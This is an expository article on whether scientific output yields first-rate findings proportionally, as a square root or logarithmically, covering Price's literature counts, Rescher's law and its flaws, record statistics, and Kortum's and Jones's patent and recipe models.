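# Logarithmic returns in science: whether more research output brings more first-rate findings

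## Growing output and three ways it could pay off

Logarithmic returns in science is the hypothesis that each time the world's total research output multiplies by a fixed factor, it yields the same number of additional first-rate findings. If growth from 10,000 papers to 100,000 adds 25 such findings, growth from 100,000 to a million adds only 25 more, despite requiring ten times as many new papers. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that science behaves this way. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued that a small elite produces most of what later science uses, which would make the number of papers a poor guide to progress. Others hold that important results rise in proportion to the number of researchers or papers.

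Output means the cumulative total of research results, which most studies count in papers. Yearly output is the amount added in a single year. A first-rate result is a finding of the highest importance, but researchers have not agreed on a test for that. They have tried prizes, mentions in histories and textbooks, and citation counts. A pattern that appears under one test can disappear under another.

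### How fast the literature has grown

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned counting papers into a method. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, Price (1951) counted the entries in *Physics Abstracts* from 1900 onward and the papers in a small branch of mathematics, the theory of determinants and matrices. Physics grew exponentially between the wars, meaning that each year's increase was proportional to what already existed. The mathematical field doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then produced a roughly constant number of papers a year. Price considered a doubling every ten or eleven years typical of a field growing exponentially.

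In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), Price widened the range for the doubling time to 10 to 15 years. He said growth had continued at this rate since Newton's day, for a total increase of a little under a millionfold. Most later counts have put the doubling time close to 15 years, which means growth of just under 5% a year.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price warned that continued growth would soon require more scientists than there were people, and he spoke of a "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, call the prediction strikingly false, since mainstream journals in science, engineering and medicine now carry about 3.5 million new research papers a year. That is a little unfair to Price, who by 1965 expected growth to slow in the richest countries and thought that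 developing countries could keep world growth at its usual pace.

The most thorough long-run estimate comes from Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*. They fitted one statistical model to four literature databases, one of which covers papers as far back as 1665, and found average growth of 4.10% a year, a doubling every 17.3 years. The average hides large swings:

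- 2.87% a year up to the end of the Napoleonic Wars
- 5.62% during the Industrial Revolution
- 3.78% from 1881 to 1952, through two world wars and two depressions
- 5.08% since 1952, a doubling every 14.0 years

They also tried a curve that levels off at a ceiling, as Price had predicted growth would. It fitted the literature as a whole worse than plain exponential growth did.

*A Century of Science* (2017) puts the doubling time for 1900 to 2015 at 12 years, or growth of nearly 6% a year, which is faster than Bornmann and colleagues found for any part of the twentieth century. Differences in the databases probably explain much of the gap. The gap is large over a hundred years, since a doubling every 12 years multiplies the literature about 320 times and a doubling every 14 years about 140 times.

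Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026) report in *Growth of global science* that yearly output in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, grew 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2021, roughly tripling. The number of university researchers in the 47 countries they followed only about doubled, and papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3 a year, with little further gain after 2015. Because papers grew faster than researchers, a claim that discoveries keep pace with one need not hold for the other.

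### Cumulative and yearly output

Tijssen and colleagues note that yearly output fell by 5% in 2023. They attribute the drop to the Covid-19 pandemic and expect it to be temporary. Cumulative output still rose that year because researchers published millions of new papers.

When growth is steady, the distinction hardly matters, since both totals grow at the same percentage rate. Price preferred cumulative totals because they smooth out fluctuations without losing accuracy. He also calculated that, with steady doubling every ten or eleven years, scientists publishing at the current rate could have produced the entire earlier literature in about sixteen years. At the growth rate since 1952, it would take about twenty years.

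When growth is sudden, yearly output rises much faster than cumulative output. For example, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading conferences on artificial intelligence accepted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold rise in yearly output. Over those eleven years they accepted about 56,800 papers in total, a fifth of them in 2024. The return curves below use cumulative output, so a jump in yearly output moves science along them only gradually.

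In 1951, Price recognized another problem with counting papers, which was that some were "obviously much more important than others". He still gave every paper equal weight, arguing that this was justified as long as the mix of good and bad papers stayed about the same over time. He thought it had for the years he studied, but he had grave doubts about earlier periods. Much of the later debate about returns is over whether the mix does stay the same.

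### Three return curves

If the mix stays the same, returns are proportional, so ten times as many papers bring ten times as many first-rate results. The main alternatives are that first-rate results grow as a power of output, usually the square root, or as its logarithm. The base-ten logarithm of a number is how many tens must be multiplied together to reach it, which is four for 10,000, five for 100,000 and six for a million. Multiplying output by ten therefore adds one to its logarithm, and doubling output adds about 0.3, whether from ten papers to twenty or from a million to two million.

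This comparison assumes that a literature of 10,000 papers contains 100 first-rate results. If N is the number of papers, proportional returns are N/100, square-root returns are √N, and logarithmic returns are 25 × log₁₀ N. The starting figure of 100 is arbitrary, but each column would grow by the same percentages from any other starting figure.

| Output (papers) | Proportional returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
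|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 316 (0.32%) | 125 (0.125%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 150 (0.015%) |

The number of first-rate results rises in every column. Their share of output stays at 1% under proportional returns and falls in the other two columns. "Thinning" refers to this fall in share, which can happen even when there are more great discoveries than ever before.

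The averages in the table also overstate the share of first-rate results among the newest papers. At a million papers, square-root returns give one first-rate result per 1,000 papers overall but only one per 2,000 among new papers. With logarithmic returns, the figures are about one per 6,700 overall and one per 92,000 among new papers. A study of recent papers alone should therefore find a much lower share than a study of the whole stock, even if both measure the same curve.

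At the growth rate since 1952, output takes about 46 years to rise tenfold. First-rate results would double every 14 years under proportional returns and every 28 years under square-root returns. Under logarithmic returns, they would arrive at a constant number per year, indefinitely. Rescher drew this consequence himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* summarizes his view that knowledge is the logarithm of information, so exponential growth in information brings only linear growth in knowledge. A historian who counted great discoveries decade by decade would see no decline, although those discoveries would be a shrinking share of all output.

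Dividing the doubling time of all output by that of first-rate results gives an estimate of the exponent in a power law, the power to which output is raised. A review of Price's 1963 book in The New York Review of Books gives his doubling times as 10 to 15 years for all science and 20 years for very good work. The exponent is therefore between one half, which is the square root, and three quarters. If output rose a hundredfold, first-rate results would rise tenfold under the square root and about 32-fold with an exponent of three quarters. Price's figures thus support the claim that first-rate work shrinks as a share of output more firmly than they support the square root in particular.

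In the 1965 paper, Price also suggested that an author's step from a first paper to a second is about as hard as the step from the 10th to the 20th or the 100th to the 200th, so total difficulty grows as the logarithm of the number of papers. He conjectured that the logarithm of the number of authors or journals likewise measures the stature of a field's core literature. He was drawing an analogy with the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which holds that sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus, and he offered no count of discoveries to support it.

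### Thinning, concentration and rising cost

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that can be true or false separately. These are thinning; concentration, the claim that a few people produce most of the first-rate results; and rising cost, the claim that each first-rate result takes more money or labour than the one before.

Concentration and thinning can occur separately. If exactly 1% of papers are first-rate in every generation and the same small group of scientists writes all of them, concentration is extreme but there is no thinning. The reverse is true if the share falls from 1% to 0.1% while luck scatters the successes evenly across the profession. Cost can also change on its own. If every experiment comes to need a larger machine, a first-rate result becomes more expensive even though the share of papers that are first-rate has not changed. But thinning does make each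 first-rate result more expensive if the price of an average paper stays constant. In the table's last step, one more first-rate result takes 100 additional papers under proportional returns, about 1,300 under square-root returns and 36,000 under logarithmic returns.

Price made all three claims, which is one reason they are easily confused. He wrote about concentration in 1965, saying that about half the literature comes from roughly the square root of the number of authors. In a country with a million publishing scientists, 1,000 of them would write half the papers and probably account for 70 to 80% of the important content. Later counts have mostly failed to match the square-root figure, though they confirm that publication is very unequal. His claim about thinning was that the number of good scientists grows as the square root of the number of all scientists. This is separate from the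 rule about authors, which describes who writes the papers at a given moment and could hold even if the share of first-rate papers never changed.

The review reports Price's view that spending on research rises as the square of the number of scientists. Tripling the number of good scientists would then take nine times as many scientists and 81 times the money, or 27 times as much for each good scientist. Thinning accounts for a factor of three in that increase, because the share of scientists who are good would fall to a third of its earlier level. The remaining factor of nine comes from the higher cost of every scientist. Better equipment or cheaper labour could reduce that cost, but would not change the factor due to thinning.

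Rescher's central claim is logarithmic thinning, and the Coles' is concentration. Baker and colleagues come closest to the proportional view. They argue that the spread of universities has let science grow while sustaining its quality, and they reject the view that recent citation studies show a decline. However, they do not commit to the claim that important results rise in strict proportion to papers, and quality could be sustained in a loose sense even with some thinning at the very top.

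### Why AI-written research makes the question pressing

For three centuries, the number of people trained to do research largely determined how fast output grew. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and computer code, could loosen that limit. A tenfold increase in output, which would take about 46 years at the growth rate since 1952, might then come much sooner. Its value would depend heavily on how the number of first-rate results grows with output. In the table, going from 100,000 papers to a million adds 9,000 first-rate results under proportional returns, 684 under square-root returns and 25 under logarithmic returns.

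Researchers disagree about how much large language models have already changed science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), a Cornell University study of 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post before formal publication), describes the models as rapidly reshaping scientific research. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. They found that most trends from before 2023 had continued, apart from shifts in the frequency of some words. Their data end in 2025, so they cannot show the effects of more recent systems.

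AI could also make paper counts a less reliable measure. Price's defence of counting papers depended on a stable mix of good and bad work. If AI makes routine papers much easier to produce but first-rate ones stay as hard as before, the share of first-rate results will fall even if nature has become no harder to understand. If AI is better at hard problems than at producing routine papers, the share could rise. In either case, a curve fitted to papers written by people may not fit later ones.

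## Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Rescher set out his law in *Scientific Progress* (1978), a book on the economics of research in the natural sciences. He built on the physicist Max Planck's remark that "with every advance [in science] the difficulty of the task is increased", which he quotes in *Epistemology* (2003). Rescher called this Planck's principle of increasing effort, and he tried to explain why it holds and how fast the effort has to grow. In *Moral issues relating to the economics of new knowledge* (1982), he asked, as an economist would, whether a fixed amount of effort keeps yielding equally significant results as science advances.

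### An arms race against nature

His explanation begins with instruments. Physicists can study matter at extreme temperatures or energies only if they have equipment that produces them. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) compared research to exploring a space whose dimensions are physical quantities such as temperature, pressure and field strength. Better equipment lets researchers explore a new region of this space. Once they have found what matters there, they need more powerful equipment.

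In *Epistemology* Rescher held that each level of technology makes only a finite number of substantial results accessible, and that each further level costs steeply more to reach. He called this an arms race against nature, because scientists have to keep raising their spending to make the same gain. He also denied that science could count on the savings manufacturers get from making the same product many times, because repeating a discovery does not produce a new one.

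Suppose each level of instruments yields ten first-rate findings and costs ten times as much as the level before. If the first level costs $1 million, three levels cost $111 million and yield 30 findings, while six levels cost $111 billion and yield 60. Doubling the number of findings takes a thousand times as much money, so the returns on spending are logarithmic.

Both halves of the assumption matter. If each level costs four times as much as the last but yields twice as many findings, findings grow roughly as the square root of spending. If the yield rises as fast as the cost, findings grow in proportion to spending. Rescher can easily show that costs have risen, since radio telescopes, low-temperature physics and lunar geology all need money from national governments, sometimes from several at once. It is harder to show that a new level of instruments yields no more than the old one.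 *Scientific Progress* treats the distribution of findings as an assumption and defends it by an analogy with exploration and prospecting, but prospectors with a better drill sometimes reach a deposit larger than any near the surface.

The argument so far concerns rising cost, which is separate from thinning. To connect the two, Rescher supposes that information accumulates roughly in proportion to the resources spent gathering it. The logarithmic law does not need this proportion to be exact. If spending rose as the square of output, the logarithm of spending would be twice the logarithm of output, and returns would be logarithmic in both. The square-root law is more sensitive to the assumption. If findings grew as the square root of spending, and spending as the square of output, findings would be proportional to output and there would be no thinning.

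### Deriving the logarithm from significance

*Epistemology* also derives the law without referring to instruments. Rescher distinguishes information, any collection of supposedly correct statements, from knowledge, the significant part of that information. His preference for pink over purple would be merely information, while the theory of relativity is knowledge, or at least our best current estimate of it, since he does not require knowledge in this sense to be true. He writes I for the volume of information, estimated from the size of the literature, and K for the volume of knowledge. In the terms used so far, I is output and K is the number of first-rate results, apart from a choice of units.

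The derivation has three steps:

1. The significance of new information is the proportion by which it enlarges the existing stock, written ΔI/I. A hundred papers enlarge a literature of 1,000 by 10%, but a literature of 100,000 by only 0.1%.
2. New information counts as knowledge if its significance exceeds a fixed threshold, q.
3. Total knowledge is the sum of the proportional increases. In calculus this is the integral of dI/I, which equals the logarithm of I plus a constant. Choosing the units to suit, Rescher writes K = log I.

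Total knowledge grows as the logarithm of the number of papers because each new paper adds knowledge in inverse proportion to the number already published. As the literature grows from one million to two million papers, each new paper adds about a thousandth as much as one did when it grew from 1,000 to 2,000. There are a thousand times as many new papers, so both doublings add the same amount of knowledge.

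Rescher illustrates the effect with a table. In his units, 100 items of information contain one unit of knowledge, 1,000 contain two, 10,000 contain three and 100,000 contain four. Knowledge quadruples, but its share of information falls from 1% to 0.004%.

In *Epistemetrics* (2006), Rescher named the law after the historian Edward Gibbon, who observed in his memoirs that a year is a tenth of the life a person can remember at twenty, but only a fortieth at fifty. If a year's weight in experience is its share of the remembered years before it, total experience grows as the logarithm of those years. He likens this to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's proposal that the value of extra money depends on how much a person already has. Like the Weber–Fechner law, which Price had borrowed earlier, these comparisons are about how large something seems, since a year at fifty is as long as a year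 at twenty. The comparison therefore cannot settle whether a discovery in a large science really is smaller or only looks small beside everything already known.

### Steady growth and zero growth

If output I grows exponentially, I = cᵗ, where t is time in years and c is the factor by which output grows each year. Then K = log I = t × log c, so K rises by the same amount, log c, each year. This is the constant progress that Rescher claimed for science. He used a doubling time of about 15 years for the literature.

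Under K = log I, the pace of first-rate discovery is constant only if output grows at a steady rate. The pace is proportional to the percentage growth of output, whatever the size of the literature, so a science growing at 2% a year would make first-rate discoveries at about two fifths the pace of one growing at 5%. If the law were exact, the growth rates that Bornmann and colleagues found would mean that first-rate discoveries came about a third more slowly from 1881 to 1952, when relativity and quantum mechanics were developed, than during the Industrial Revolution.

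Rescher expected exponential growth to end because no society can keep raising its spending on science faster than its income. He thought investment would at best level off, so that the same amount of new information would arrive each year. Then I grows in proportion to t, K grows as log t, and the pace of progress falls as 1/t. Here t must be counted from the date when the literature would have begun if it had always grown by its final yearly amount. Price's calculation, updated to the growth rate since 1952, puts that date about twenty years before exponential growth stops. The table shows how the yearly number of first-rate results would change from then on under each return curve.

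| Years after growth stops | Output, relative to when growth stopped | Pace under proportional returns | Pace under square-root returns | Pace under logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 2 | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| 60 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 180 | 10 | 100% | 32% | 10% |

If returns are logarithmic, an amount of progress that used to take 14 years would take 20, the next equal amount would take 40, and the one after that 80. Rescher predicted that people would come to see the five centuries from about 1650 as an age of "Science Explosion", as distinct and finite as the Bronze Age.

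Goudge (1981), in *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research*, uses the language of the philosopher Charles Peirce to describe the outcome as science approaching zero growth asymptotically. The pace of discovery approaches zero, but the total keeps rising without limit, as a logarithm does, and Rescher insisted that there would always be new phenomena to find. He thought science was held back by the cost of reaching them rather than by any shortage of intelligence. The slowdown he predicted would begin only if growth in output slowed, and output has so far kept growing at about 5% a year.

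### Quality levels

Rescher (2006) concedes in *Quality Retardation* that equating knowledge with first-rate information is "something of an oversimplification". Findings come in many grades, from routine to first-rate. He argues that higher grades contain fewer findings and grow more slowly, and in *Scientific Progress* he gave the grades different growth laws. Intermediate grades grow as output raised to a power such as three quarters or one half, and only the first-rate grade grows as the logarithm of output. The table applies these laws to a literature of N papers, leaving out constants.

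| Quality level | Growth law | At 10,000 papers | At 1,000,000 papers | Doubling time if output doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All output | N | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 15 years |
| Intermediate | N to the power 3/4 | 1,000 | about 31,600 | 20 years |
| Higher | √N | 100 | 1,000 | 30 years |
| First-rate | log₁₀ N | 4 | 6 | None: a constant number a year |

In *Epistemology* Rescher says that important results have doubled perhaps every 30 years. With output doubling every 15 years, this means the number of important results grows as the square root of output. Price's estimate that very good work doubles every 20 years would instead make it grow as the three-quarters power of output. Rescher and Price may have used different standards of quality, or one of their estimates may be wrong.

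Rescher's logarithm for first-rate findings does not continue the series of roots used for the lower quality levels. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, cites Schubert's review of the 1978 book and points out that roots of output are not mathematically equivalent to the logarithm. As long as output grows exponentially, so does any positive power of it. An exponent of one quarter gives a doubling every 60 years, and an exponent of one tenth gives a doubling every 150 years. No positive exponent gives the constant progress that Rescher claimed for first-rate science.

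He could answer by ranking the levels by how fast the chance of success falls. The chance that the next paper qualifies falls as N to the power −1/4 at the three-quarters level and as N to the power −1/2 at the square-root level. If it falls as 1/N, the total grows as log N, so the logarithm does belong at the end of the series, but it is a borderline case. If the chance fell even slightly faster, say as N to the power −1.1, the total could never exceed some finite number, and first-rate discovery would eventually run out. Rescher believes that progress is endless but ever costlier, so he has little room for error about how quickly the chance falls.

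Small powers and logarithms are also hard to tell apart in practice. When the number of papers, N, rises from 10,000 to a million, log N grows by 50% and N to the power 0.1 grows by 58%. A historian would need a very accurate count of first-rate results to tell which one fits better.

Rescher grades a finding by how much scientists would have to rewrite if they gave it up: the whole textbook, a chapter, a section, a paragraph, a sentence or a footnote. He calls this a cognitive Richter scale, after the earthquake scale on which each step up means a tenfold increase in shaking. Great discoveries become a smaller share of output only if the chance that a paper reaches the top of the scale falls as papers accumulate. Otherwise they could be extremely rare and still increase in proportion to output, just as doubling the number of earthquakes, with nothing else changed, would double the rare ones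 above magnitude 8.

Rescher's own levels suggest that the details of the standard matter to the evaluation, although he says they "do not affect the fundamental shape" of it. Depending on the standard, the same history of science shows findings doubling every 15 years, doubling every 30 years or not accelerating at all.

### Problems in the derivation

The three-step derivation does not depend on how nature works. Anyone who values each addition by the proportion it adds to the existing total will get a logarithm when they sum the values, whatever is being added. Rescher uses a moving standard, which judges a finding against what scientists have already achieved, whereas a fixed standard would judge findings from every period by the same criteria. One odd consequence of his choice is that if publishers released enough worthless papers tonight to double the literature, a discovery announced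 tomorrow would have half the significance of the same discovery announced yesterday.

Rescher could reply that importance is relative. A discovery that would replace half the chapters in a thin textbook may replace only a section in a thick one, and so change a smaller part of our picture of nature. This is a reasonable meaning of importance. But logarithmic thinning could then occur simply because science has grown, even if discoveries were just as hard to make as before, or just as useful in medicine and industry.

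Another problem is using the size of the literature to measure information. Two papers of the same length published in the same week enlarge the literature by the same proportion, even if one introduces relativity and the other is routine. The formula therefore gives them equal significance, although Rescher starts from the premise that items of information are not equal. He describes the size of the literature as only a first estimate, and he could let ΔI include everything that a finding leads others to work out. Relativity would then score very highly, but no one could calculate that score from a count of papers when the finding was published, and the formula would lose its simple link between output and knowledge.

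The threshold in step 2 also conflicts with the integral in step 3. If the threshold is 1% and papers are added one at a time, the 101st paper enlarges the literature by exactly 1% and every later paper by less. Under the threshold rule, no first-rate discovery can follow the 101st paper. Yet the integral keeps rising, from 4.6 at 101 papers to 13.8 at a million (in natural logarithms), because it includes the increases below the threshold. The value of q does not appear in K = log I.

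The natural way to repair the argument is to judge whole bodies of work instead of single papers. If one unit of knowledge arrives each time the literature grows by 10%, a tenfold increase in the literature always adds about 24 units, as a logarithm requires. But one unit then takes 1,000 papers when the literature has 10,000, and 100,000 papers when it has a million. We have to assume that each of these blocks contains one first-rate result, which is what the law was supposed to establish. Psychologists who apply similar reasoning to sensation can measure the size of a step by asking people whether they notice a difference between two weights or two lights, but Rescher has no comparable test for a step in knowledge.

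### Doubling knowledge

Rescher twice writes that "To double knowledge we must quadruple information." That would be true if knowledge grew as the square root of information. If K = log I, doubling knowledge means squaring the amount of information, so a literature of 10,000 papers would have to reach 100 million, and a literature of a million would have to reach a trillion. Quadrupling doubles knowledge only when the literature grows from four items to 16. In Rescher's own table, which uses slightly different units, knowledge doubles from one unit to two when information grows tenfold, and from two to four when it grows a hundredfold.

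The error may be a slip, but Rescher's illustrations support two different curves. He notes that n concepts form n² two-concept combinations. If knowledge is the number of concepts and information the number of combinations, then knowledge is the square root of information, and doubling knowledge does take four times as much information. He also compares inquiry to the game of Twenty Questions, in which each yes-or-no question doubles the number of possibilities a player can distinguish, so twenty questions distinguish about a million. Here knowledge, measured in questions, is the logarithm of information, measured in possibilities.

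One illustration combines ideas in pairs and the other in every possible way. Neither shows how many papers scientists will write, because most possible combinations interest no one, and a single combination can be the subject of thousands of papers.

Rescher reasons similarly about two fields taken together, saying that their information multiplies while their knowledge adds, because log(I₁ × I₂) = log I₁ + log I₂. Information may multiply in this way if it means possible combinations, but numbers of papers add. Two fields with 10,000 papers each have 20,000 between them, not 100 million. With base-ten logarithms, the law gives each field four units of knowledge, for a total of eight, but it gives a single field of 20,000 papers only 4.3. The law therefore cannot hold with the same constants both for each field and for science as a whole.

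The difference is very large when there are many fields. A hundred fields of 10,000 papers have 400 units of knowledge between them, compared with six for a single field of a million papers. If science grew entirely by founding new fields of the same size, returns would be proportional to output even though returns within each field were logarithmic. Rescher was aware of the problem, and *Scientific Progress* has a chapter on how returns within particular areas add up and on the productive effect of new disciplines. In *Epistemology* he applies the rising cost of discovery to "any matured branch of natural science", a more modest claim than a law for all of science. The law would hold for all of science only if the founding of fruitful new fields slowed down relative to output.

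### Simplicity, redundancy and precision

Rescher gives other arguments for diminishing returns, but most of them do not show that the returns are logarithmic in particular. He thinks that the world has comparatively simple laws and that intelligent beings are good at finding them, since such beings could not have evolved in a world without order. Someone who sees the series 01010101 can guess the rule after a few digits. This explains well why we learn so much from early data. But once they know the rule, they learn nothing from the next million digits, so returns would fall to zero and stay there. Rescher avoids this by arguing that better instruments keep producing observations that conflict with the simple theories. The argument then depends on how much we learn from each new level of instruments, as it did in 1978.

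He also points to damaged manuscripts. Scholars who can read 70% of the letters can reconstruct the phrases, with 70% of the phrases they can work out the sentences, and with 70% of the sentences they can follow the text. About a third of the letters is therefore enough. But a manuscript twice as long requires twice as many legible letters, so the example shows that text is redundant, but the returns are still proportional.

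Rescher also compares science to pumping air out of a vessel. The first 90% comes out easily, the next 9% is about as hard to remove as everything before it, and so on. This comparison implies that science has a limit, since a pump can't remove more than all the air. But a logarithm grows without limit, and Rescher denies that science has a limit.

In *Asking for More Than Truth*, the opening chapter of *Epistemetrics*, Rescher derives a logarithm in another way. He starts from the physicist Pierre Duhem's idea that a claim can become more precise only by becoming less certain. We may be quite sure that a tree is 25 feet tall, give or take five feet, and surer still if we allow ten feet either way. Rescher writes this trade-off as security × detail = constant. Its graph is the curve y = c/x, and the area under that curve grows as the logarithm of x. He takes the area as a measure of how much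 high-quality information is available. The mathematics is correct, but x is the security or detail of a claim, and Rescher states no connection between it and the number of papers, so the result is not evidence that knowledge grows as the logarithm of output.

### Can importance be measured?

Rescher needs a way to tell which findings are important. His chapter on quality proposes measuring a finding's importance by the space it occupies in texts and, as an approximation, by the number of citations it receives. The reasoning is that findings are tools, and people use important tools often. But a tool that fits only one job may be indispensable for it, and a common tool may have many substitutes. Citations also depend on fashion and academic politics, and authors sometimes cite a paper at length because they think it is wrong.

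Rescher could answer that such distortions would disappear in an ideal textbook, which would give each finding the space it deserves. He does describe knowledge as information organized in an idealized treatise of this kind. But someone would have to judge the importance of findings to decide what belongs in the treatise. If a count of actual textbook pages or citations disagreed with the law, a defender could always say that the real books were not ideal.

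Rescher also uses "knowledge" in three senses. Sometimes he means information above a threshold of significance, sometimes information that fits into a coherent system, and sometimes only the greatest discoveries. These could grow at different rates. A coherent account of chemistry, for example, includes thousands of routine facts about particular compounds, so its growth might be closer to that of one of the intermediate quality levels than to the logarithm. Rescher cites the number of major prizes and the size of textbooks as signs of linear growth, but these measure different kinds of knowledge.

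First-rate discoveries can reduce the information that scientists need. Electromagnetic theory brought electricity, magnetism and light under one set of equations, so physicists could derive results they had previously learned separately. If the information I were defined as the length of the shortest adequate account of nature, such a discovery could make ΔI negative, which would be a loss of knowledge under Rescher's formula. Measuring I by the size of the literature avoids this only because the old papers are still included in the total.

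Rescher replies that simplification in one respect brings complication in another. Physicists explain more with fewer principles, but the mathematics becomes more elaborate and students take longer to reach the frontier. He predicts that by the time physicists have a grand unified theory, their science will be almost too complex to comprehend. He may be right, but how hard a theory is to learn does not show whether it came from a few great discoveries or many.

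## Other routes to a logarithm: records and the best of many tries

Rescher's derivation gives a logarithm whatever nature is like. A stronger case would derive the logarithm from how discoveries happen, and probability theory offers one. If research results are random draws of varying quality, and a result counts as first-rate when it beats every earlier one, then the number of first-rate results grows as the logarithm of output. This result does not depend on assumptions about instruments, costs or the meaning of knowledge.

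### Counting records

Statisticians call a draw that beats all earlier ones a record. The proof takes two lines:

1. If the draws are independent, come from the same distribution and never tie, each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth draw is a record with probability 1/n.
2. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58.

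The natural logarithm, ln, of a number rises by about 2.3 each time the number grows tenfold. A thousand draws produce about 7.5 records on average, a million about 14 and ten million about 17. The last nine million draws have a one-in-ten chance of producing no record, because the best of the ten million is equally likely to fall in any tenth of them, including the first.

Sabhapandit (2019) explains in *Extremes and Records* that the result holds for any continuous distribution of quality. The expected number of records is therefore the same whether works of genius are fairly common or extremely rare. The actual number has a standard deviation of about 3.6 at a million draws, so one history of science might contain 11 records and another 18 under identical conditions.

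Rescher's law requires the chance that the next paper is first-rate to fall as 1/N, a borderline rate that he had no independent reason to expect. This argument supplies a reason, because the chance that the next paper sets a record has to fall at exactly that rate.

Fourteen records are far too few to be all the first-rate results in a million papers, but each field has its own ranking. A million papers split evenly among a thousand fields would produce about 7,500 records. The number of records grows logarithmically within each field, and the total depends on how quickly scientists start new fields, as it did for Rescher.

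### The quality of the best draw

A count of records doesn't show how much each one improves on the last. After n draws, the next has about a 1/n chance of beating the best, so the best is typically close to the quality that only one draw in n exceeds. That level depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly high-quality draws become rare.

With an exponential tail, the share of draws that reach a given quality falls by the same factor for each extra unit of quality. With a Pareto tail, which is much heavier, the share falls by the same factor for each doubling of quality. The table shows the quality that one draw in n exceeds. The units differ between rows, so only the growth along each row matters.

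| Upper tail | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion | Growth of the best draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (uniform from 0 to 1) | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 | Approaches a ceiling |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | Roughly the square root of ln n |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | ln n |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 | √n |

With an exponential tail, each record beats the one before by the same amount on average, so quality rises linearly with the number of records. With a Pareto tail, each record beats the one before by the same percentage on average. With a normal tail, the improvements shrink. All four rows have the same expected number of records, so a science with 14 great discoveries could be near its ceiling, or its latest discovery could be far better than all the earlier ones.

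There is little direct evidence about which kind of tail research has. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, argue for a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 1.5, which would make the best draw 4.6 times as good for every tenfold increase in draws. But they use film revenues as a stand-in, because companies keep poor records of what their research earns. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took $868 million, almost 40 times as much as the film ranked hundredth. That gap shows how unequal success can be in a business that depends on talent and luck, but it is weak evidence about physics or medicine.

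The benefit of many tries also depends on recognizing the best one. The Effective Altruism Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* proves that even someone who always picks the best of n proposals gets at most logarithmic gains, unless the distribution of proposal quality has a heavy tail. Someone who picked at random would gain nothing from a larger n.

### Patents as records

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, the economist Samuel Kortum (1997) used records to explain why the number of patents a year and the growth rate of productivity had stayed roughly constant even though research employment in the United States had grown sixfold in four decades.

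Kortum (1994) set out an earlier version of the model in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*. Each idea is a random draw that improves one product, and an inventor can patent it only if it beats all previous ideas for that product. The distribution that ideas are drawn from never changes. If the stock of ideas grows 5% a year, a product with 1,000 past ideas gets 50 new ones, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a patent. A product with a million past ideas gets 50,000, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Both products average one patent every 20 years, although the second takes a thousand times as much research. Rescher claimed the same constant flow for first-rate discoveries.

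A constant flow of patents produces steady percentage growth in productivity only if each patent improves on the last by the same percentage on average. Kortum shows that this requires a Pareto tail. The growth rate of productivity is then the growth rate of the stock of ideas divided by the Pareto exponent. If the stock grows 5% a year and the exponent is 2, productivity grows 2.5% a year.

In the early 1990s, the patent figures seemed to fit the model. Kortum reports no trend from 1952 to 1990 in the number of patents that France, Germany, Britain and the United States granted to their own residents, although Japan's number rose. He left out patents granted to foreign residents, and including them would have given the American series a clear upward trend. Companies might also have been patenting a smaller share of their inventions. Kortum had earlier concluded that this was part of the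 explanation, but surveys of research managers did not support it.

The yearly flow of patents is no longer constant. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, notes that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain some of the increase, so he also uses Kelly and colleagues' count of breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The yearly number of breakthroughs rose about fourfold from 1900 to 1980 and about eightfold from 1980 to 2002. Growth was uneven, with little change between 1950 and 1980, and computing and electronics account for much of the later rise. Even without those fields, breakthroughs grew 2% a year from 1950 to 2002, whereas Kortum's model implies no growth.

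### Combining ideas

Jones also uses random draws, but draws from recipes that combine existing ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or left out, so N ingredients make 2ᴺ recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million and 40 make about a trillion. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe's quality grows as the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to N. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 therefore doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows 2% a year, the best recipe's quality does too, without Kortum's Pareto tail.

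This does not work for every distribution. With normal draws, quality grows at half the rate of ingredients. A lognormal distribution has a heavier tail than an exponential one and makes growth accelerate without limit. A sufficiently thin tail makes percentage growth fall toward zero. Jones's result requires a tail between these extremes, but many familiar distributions have one.

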